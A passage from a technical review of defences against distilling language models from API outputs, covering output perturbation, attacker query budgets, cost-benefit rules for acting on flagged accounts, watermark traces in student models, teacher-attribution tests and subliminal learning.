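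In the simplest case, without prompts, K accounts that each make T requests collect only T different samples instead of K × T. The usual bound on the student's error on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(K × T). For 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times larger than with independent samples.

Diao and colleagues tested the method with a 397B Qwen teacher. The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent.

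| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The students lost 19% to 44% of what they would otherwise have gained, so most of the benefit of distillation remained. The training data also suited the method because every question appeared in ten wordings, whereas a more varied collection would contain fewer near-duplicates.

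The method's great advantage is that the provider can apply it to everyone, so it doesn't depend on a detector. But it is "lossless" only for each account taken separately. If thirty pupils each ask for a poem about autumn from a new account, they may all get much the same poem. Diao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for academic evaluators who use many accounts, and recommend giving them access without the shared randomness.

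### Changing the style for flagged customers

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, propose altering responses only for customers a detector has flagged. They had Gemma 3 12B answer 200 questions plainly and then in each of four styles: informal notes, a digression into an unrelated subject, a wrong start followed by a correction, and dense jargon. For each style, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activations between the styled and plain answers. Adding this average difference to the activations while the model writes pushes it towards that style. The style varies at random from request to request.

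Students trained on the altered text lost roughly 6% to 12% of their accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500, while the teacher's accuracy changed little. Responses took 18% longer in total, mostly because they contained more words. In the same tests, antidistillation sampling left out the final answer in 19% of responses, compared with 1% for the change of style.

The detector is the weak point of this defense. Students performed clearly worse only when at least 75% of their training responses were altered, and at 50% or less they did about as well as with normal text. A threshold that keeps false flags rare may catch only 60% of extraction requests. That is enough to identify an account, but altering only those responses may not spoil the training set. The provider would therefore have to alter every response to a flagged account, even if the customer is innocent. Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave the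 harm to such customers for future research.

### The attacker a test assumes

All these results depend on how the experimenters imagined the person who collects the data. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a test should specify three things:

- the query budget, which is the total number of requests the collector can send
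- the data budget, which is the number of different prompts the collector has
- the form of access, meaning what a customer can control through the API, how the provider processes the response and what comes back

In earlier tests of output perturbation, the collector usually sent each prompt once and trained on the response. Libon and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test of antidistillation sampling with the same 5,231 problems but larger query budgets. The student's performance loss shrank from about 40% to a few per cent at some settings. In another test, they changed one feature of the API, which removed almost all the remaining protection at the larger budgets.

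They suggest basing the query budget on how many requests an honest customer would need. If the altered teacher solves each problem 70% of the time, a customer who retries until the answer is right needs on average 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, requests per problem. That makes about 7,500 requests for 5,231 problems, and a fair test should allow the collector at least as many. A stronger defence makes the honest customer retry more often, so it has to be tested against a larger budget. With budgets set this way, the stronger versions of antidistillation sampling offered almost no protection.

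The provider also has to train the test student for as long as a rival would. Javaheri and colleagues found that the measured harm from a defence can disappear when the student is later trained with reinforcement learning. The provider should therefore test a defence through its actual API, with several budgets and with further training of the student, and repeat the test whenever the API changes.

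### When the flagged customer is innocent

Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for extraction without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Altering answers does make the service worse when the detector mistakes a legitimate customer for an extractor. Suppose a hospital's software sends 1,000 questions about drug interactions, and the provider wrongly flags it and corrupts 5% of the answers. The hospital receives 50 wrong answers and can't tell which they are. In Jiang's experiment, wrong answers to 30% of requests lowered the customer's mathematics score by about 18 points and the student model's by about one.

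If a provider secretly alters the responses a safety researcher receives, the researcher isn't testing the model that other people use and may publish false results about it. Even a change in style can spoil a study of how clear a model's explanations are.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue for secrecy because a ban alerts the operator, who can open new accounts, while altered text makes the operator pay for poor data. That is an advantage over a ban, but secrecy also prevents an innocent customer from appealing, so the provider loses its best chance of discovering the mistake. The operator can also test a small student on the data before buying more, so it may not waste much money.

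### Matching the response to confidence

The provider can choose a response by comparing its expected benefit with its expected harm. Let p be the probability that a flagged account is extracting, B the benefit of the response if it is, and H the harm if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means:

p > H / (H + B)

The next table applies the rule to invented values of B and H, measured in the same units.

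| Response | Benefit, B | Harm, H | Minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check or a question about the work | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Shared usage cap for linked accounts | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Suspension with notice and a quick review | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Ban with a right of appeal | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Secretly wrong answers | 100 | 9,900 | 99% |

A provider that is 99% sure can already ban the account, so it rarely has a reason to give deliberately wrong answers. Secretly changing the style of answers while keeping them correct does less harm, but it should require at least as much confidence as a ban, since the customer can't object to a change they don't know about. Measures that apply to everyone, such as summarised reasoning or shared randomness, don't need a confidence level, but the provider has to justify them against the total harm to ordinary customers.

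Confidence that an account is extracting should come from reviewed cases, because a detector's score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of such accounts are extracting. If reviewers examine 200 accounts with similar scores and find that 120 were extracting, the confidence for that group is 60%. Under the table's values, that justifies a suspension with a quick review but not a ban. The harm also varies with the customer. A suspension that annoys a hobbyist could stop a hospital's service, so the provider should require higher confidence before restricting a hospital and should telephone first. If the customer's explanation holds up, the provider should lift the restriction and refund any charges it caused.

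## Testing whether a finished model was trained on another's outputs

Traffic records show who requested a provider's outputs but rarely whether those outputs were used in training. Once a rival's model is public, the provider can test the model itself for evidence that they were. The choice of tests depends on how much of the model the tester can see.

| Access to the suspect model | What the tester can do |
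|---|---|
| Text only | Count watermarked tokens, compare style, ask the model who made it |
| Token probabilities | Detect much fainter watermarks, measure how familiar another model's text is |
| Weights | All of the above, and compare the weights with those of an earlier version |

A tester who sees only text can't be certain which model wrote it. Anthropic says Moonshot passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, those answers would have closely matched Claude's in a test, whether or not Kimi was trained on Claude's outputs.

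A model's answer when asked about its origin is weak evidence of how it was trained. If a model identifies itself as ChatGPT, the service may have forwarded the question to ChatGPT, or the model may have learned that answer from web pages that quote ChatGPT. A correct name doesn't rule out training on another model's outputs, because a developer can easily train a model to give that name.

### How a watermark leaves a trace

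A watermark is a statistical pattern placed in generated text so that someone with a secret key can recognise it later. The studies below build on the method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which can leave a trace in a student as follows:

1. Before the teacher writes a token, the software combines the last few tokens with the secret key to select a "green list", for example half of the vocabulary. The list changes with the preceding tokens and looks random to anyone without the key.
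2. The software raises the scores of the green tokens slightly. In the example of the cat, suppose that only "sofa" is green and its score rises by 1. The probabilities of "mat", "sofa" and "moon" change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.52, 0.40 and 0.07.
3. A rival trains a student on the text. The student becomes slightly more likely to write "sofa" after the same preceding words.
4. The provider runs the student on many texts, works out the green list at each position and counts how often the student's token is on it.

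The pattern is strong in the marked text itself. One passage in the 2023 paper would have contained about 9 green tokens by chance and contained 28. A student's preference is much fainter, so the provider has to count many more tokens. Suppose half of the vocabulary is green and the student picks a green token 52% of the time:

| Tokens counted | Green by chance | Green found | Exact p-value | Simple upper limit |
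|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 520 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,800 | below 10^-15 | about 10^-14 |

The p-value is the chance that a model with no exposure to the marked text would produce at least this many green tokens. The exact value is the chance of getting at least 5,200 heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. The last column uses a formula from Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, which never understates the p-value:

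p = exp( −2n × (g − γ)² )

Here n is the number of tokens counted, g is the share of them that are green, and γ is the share expected by chance. If a provider tested 1,000 innocent models and accused each one with a p-value below 0.01, it would make about ten false accusations, so it needs a much stricter threshold.

The calculation works only if the counted tokens are independent. A student that repeats a stock phrase 500 times supplies only one piece of evidence. It may also copy green tokens from a marked prompt, which isn't evidence that it trained on marked text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports that models that had never trained on marked text got average p-values below 10^-30 when these problems were ignored. Counting each combination of tokens only once and excluding those already in the prompt raised the average to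 between 0.42 and 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

### How well the trace survives training

Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned a student model, Llama-1-7B, on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. With access to the student's token probabilities, they detected the watermark at a p-value below 1 in 100,000 when 5% of the training text was watermarked. When they had only the student's text, they needed about 10% of the training text to be watermarked and about 1.5 million tokens of student output.

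In these tests, the provider didn't know which outputs the rival had used. When it did know, marking 1% of the training data was enough for detection with either kind of access. A provider that suspects certain accounts therefore has good reason to keep the text it sent them, as far as its privacy commitments allow.

The green lists for different preceding tokens are unrelated, so the student shows a preference only after tokens it saw in the marked text. Testing a student trained on marked English text gave a p-value below 10^-50 in English, but between about 10^-8 and 10^-2 in four other languages. For the same reason, the trace is weaker when the green list depends on more preceding tokens. In one comparison, the p-value was about 10^-44 with one token, 10^-10 with two and 0.04 with four.

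Later training also weakens the trace. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student again on human-written text, the average p-value rose from 10^-15 to 10^-8, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reported that students lost the ability to write watermarked text after fine-tuning on normal text. The two results may be compatible, because a preference too faint to notice in ordinary output can still be detected across hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen positions. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work that found rivals can often weaken or remove such marks.

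Xu, Robey and colleagues tried to make the trace stronger without making the teacher's text worse. Like antidistillation sampling, their method uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. It boosts each green token in proportion to the probability the stand-in gives it, which favors words a student would readily learn over strange ones. At the same teacher accuracy on GSM8K, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 with an ordinary watermark to 0.01, which is still too weak to support an accusation.

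In another test, only some of the training text was marked, as might happen if a provider marked only suspicious traffic. The trace grew weaker as the share of marked text fell. The marking was so strong that the teacher solved only about half of the problems, and a provider would be unlikely to use it for ordinary customers.

*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses invented facts as a watermark instead of word choices. The method inserts into the training text plausible passages about something that doesn't exist, and someone with only API access can later check for the watermark by asking the model about it. This suits a publisher that wants to protect its documents, but an AI provider would have to put false statements in its customers' answers, which is hard to justify.

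All of these methods require the provider to mark the text before anyone collects it. Diao and colleagues point out that a watermark can support a legal claim after distillation but doesn't prevent it.

### Tracing a teacher without a watermark

Checking whether a student writes like its teacher hardly worked in *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from each of five teachers. Similarity in wording or meaning was almost useless for identifying the teacher. The student's text was not reliably more predictable to its own teacher than to the others, and summaries by Gemma's student were unusually hard for Gemma to predict.

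Grammar was more informative. A simple classifier used the most common sequences of four parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition ("a quiet film about"). It picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Counting words and short phrases was almost as good, at 44% to 68%. Neither method is accurate enough to support an accusation, and the student, GPT-2, is far weaker than any a company would train today.

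Rawat and colleagues got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself, which they call the reference. They collect solutions from each candidate teacher and measure the average surprisal of each solution under both models. The score is:

score = reference's surprisal − student's surprisal

A high score means that the student's later training made this teacher's text more familiar. Here is an invented example:

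| Text written by | Reference's surprisal | Student's surprisal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The student has lower surprisal on Teacher B's text than on Teacher A's, but so does the reference model. Compared with the reference, the student's surprisal fell most on Teacher A's text, so Teacher A is the more likely source. Rawat and colleagues tested a score based on this difference on 19 students they had trained themselves. It identified the right teacher for all 19, while the student's surprisal alone did so for only two. The score also worked on seven public models whose training prompts they didn't know.

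A tester with access to the student's weights can also create suitable test inputs. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, did this for image models. They trained a generator to produce images that the student classified confidently, sent these to each candidate teacher's API, and chose the teacher whose output was most similar to the student's. The method became unreliable when the student had learned more from the correct labels than from the teacher. They haven't tried it on language models.

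| Test | Access to the student | Candidate teachers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues, parts of speech | Text | 5 | 51–71% |
| Rawat and colleagues, own students | Token probabilities | 4 | 19 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues, public models | Token probabilities | 10 | 7 of 7 |
| Shi and colleagues, small images (CIFAR-10) | Weights | 4 | 87–89% |
| Shi and colleagues, larger images (ImageNet) | Weights | 3 | 75–79% |
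| Shi and colleagues, image generators | Weights | 3 | 100% |

### When the true teacher may not be on the list

The figures in the table apply only when one of the candidates is the teacher. An investigator usually doesn't know whether one is, and so has to decide whether the best match is good enough. Rawat and colleagues required the best match to beat the second-best candidate by a minimum margin on two sets of problems.

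This rule detected the teacher for all 12 students of two reasoning models but for only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no long traces. False detections were measured by removing the true teacher from the list. The test never identified a wrong model when the minimum lead had been set using other students of the same teacher, but it did in 5 of 19 cases when that teacher was new to the test. Every student in this part of the study had learned from some teacher, so the results don't show how often the test would flag a developer who hadn't distilled at all.

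Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. When the tester had only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, the score never identified R1 as the teacher. Outsiders therefore can't run most tests for training on the outputs of commercial models that hide their reasoning. The provider has its own model's full traces, but these may not help if the student was never trained on them.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the test to models whose teachers are unknown. For QwQ-32B, with its November 2024 preview as the reference, R1 was clearly the best match. R1 came out between the preview and the finished model, so Alibaba could have trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs. That would explain where the company got the examples for its "cold-start" checkpoint, though it may have used another source with a similar style.

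The evidence about other models is weaker. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1 also showed a preference for unusual characters typical of o1, but some Gemma models with no known link to o1 showed the same preference more weakly. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, the best matches were R1 and the QwQ preview, but the only OpenAI model available as a reference was the very old GPT-2 XL. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the results.

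### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats, and it then continues lists of random numbers.
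2. The researchers discard any response that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats far more often than before.

In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, the student picks up the teacher's preference because the two are copies of one model. The instruction or training that gave the teacher its preference also slightly changed the numbers it writes. Because the student has the same parameters in the same roles, learning to write those numbers pushes it in the same direction as the teacher and changes its preferences too.

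Abilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student built on a different model didn't improve. It scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

Whether traits ever pass between different models is less clear. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a million lists of numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats led a Qwen student to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few per cent.

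In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed that a preference can transfer from teacher to student without a shared starting model. They trained many students on numbers and counted those with a stronger preference than any student in the control group. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's starting model met this threshold, with a typical rise of 35 percentage points. Among students with different initial parameters and a different order of training data, 19% met it, with a typical rise of less than one point. Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't return.

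The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student to name wolves in up to 50% of its answers, but only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without that prompt, the figure was at most 13%, compared with 9% before training. They found no effect when they trained all of the student's parameters, although Tang and colleagues found one in a small Pythia model.

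Filtering the training data may therefore not remove every sign of the teacher. A peculiar preference could work as a fingerprint, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that researchers can read such traits from the changes in a student's weights. The fingerprint is strongest when the teacher and student share a starting model, but both may then have inherited the quirk from it, so the tester has to check whether the starting model already had it. If the student comes from a different family, as a Qwen model trained on Claude's text would, the absence of the teacher's quirks is almost no evidence that the student wasn't trained on its outputs.

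### Innocent explanations

A student can resemble a provider's model, or even carry its watermark, without any extraction. The main explanations call for different checks:

| Explanation | Tests it can mislead | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written text on the open web | All, including watermarks | Test the model as it was before fine-tuning |
| The same public data in both models | Style, surprisal | Test other models trained on that data |
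| A common ancestor | Style, surprisal, shared quirks | Run the same test on the ancestor |
| A licensed teacher | All | Ask for the licence and training records |

AI-written text is now hard to avoid. If one provider's model wrote only 0.01% of a trillion-token web collection, the collection contains 100 million tokens from that model. That is more than the 60 million Yang and colleagues used to teach their student model mathematics, though spread very thinly among other text. Such text can also enter training data when people hired to write examples use ChatGPT, as Sander and colleagues mention. If a trace is present before fine-tuning, the web is a plausible source. If it appears only afterwards, the developer probably used a more concentrated source, whether or not it knew where the text came from.

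Ancestry is harder to determine because many models have been trained on one another's outputs. Suppose R1 was trained on o1's outputs, and Company A then distils R1 with permission. Company A's model may resemble o1 even though the company never sent OpenAI a request. Rawat and colleagues also don't know which model their test would identify if one model writes the solutions and another rephrases them.

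### What a positive result proves

A very low p-value in a watermark test is good evidence that text marked with the provider's key reached the student's training data, provided that the key stayed secret and the provider counted the tokens correctly. It doesn't show who collected the text. A test without a watermark shows only that one candidate teacher fits better than the others tested.

Neither result measures how much text the developer used. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after a student had trained on only 32 examples, far too few to transfer much ability. A low p-value doesn't imply a large quantity of text. When Sander and colleagues trained on the same text with a learning rate ten times higher, the p-value fell from about 10^-32 to 10^-58. To estimate the quantity, a provider would have to know the developer's starting model and training method, and train its own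 students on known amounts of text.

None of the tests can show whether a developer had permission to train on another model's outputs. DeepSeek made six of the seven public models that Rawat and colleagues identified correctly, and the seventh was an openly documented research project. Alibaba may have trained QwQ-32B on R1's text, but R1's licence allows distillation. To tell whether a developer broke any terms, an investigator needs contracts and records from outside the model.

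A negative result doesn't rule out training on another model's outputs. The provider may not have marked its text, or later training may have weakened the trace. If the teacher only graded the student's own attempts, the student has copied none of the teacher's text, so tests that look for familiar text could easily miss the teacher's influence.

A provider can connect a model to particular accounts by using a separate watermark key for each group of accounts it suspects. If the rival's model favors tokens on one group's green lists, text sent to that group reached the model's training data. That text is much less likely to have come from the open web, unless someone in the group published it. The provider must correct for the number of keys it tests. With 100 keys, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 100, so 0.0001 becomes 0.01.
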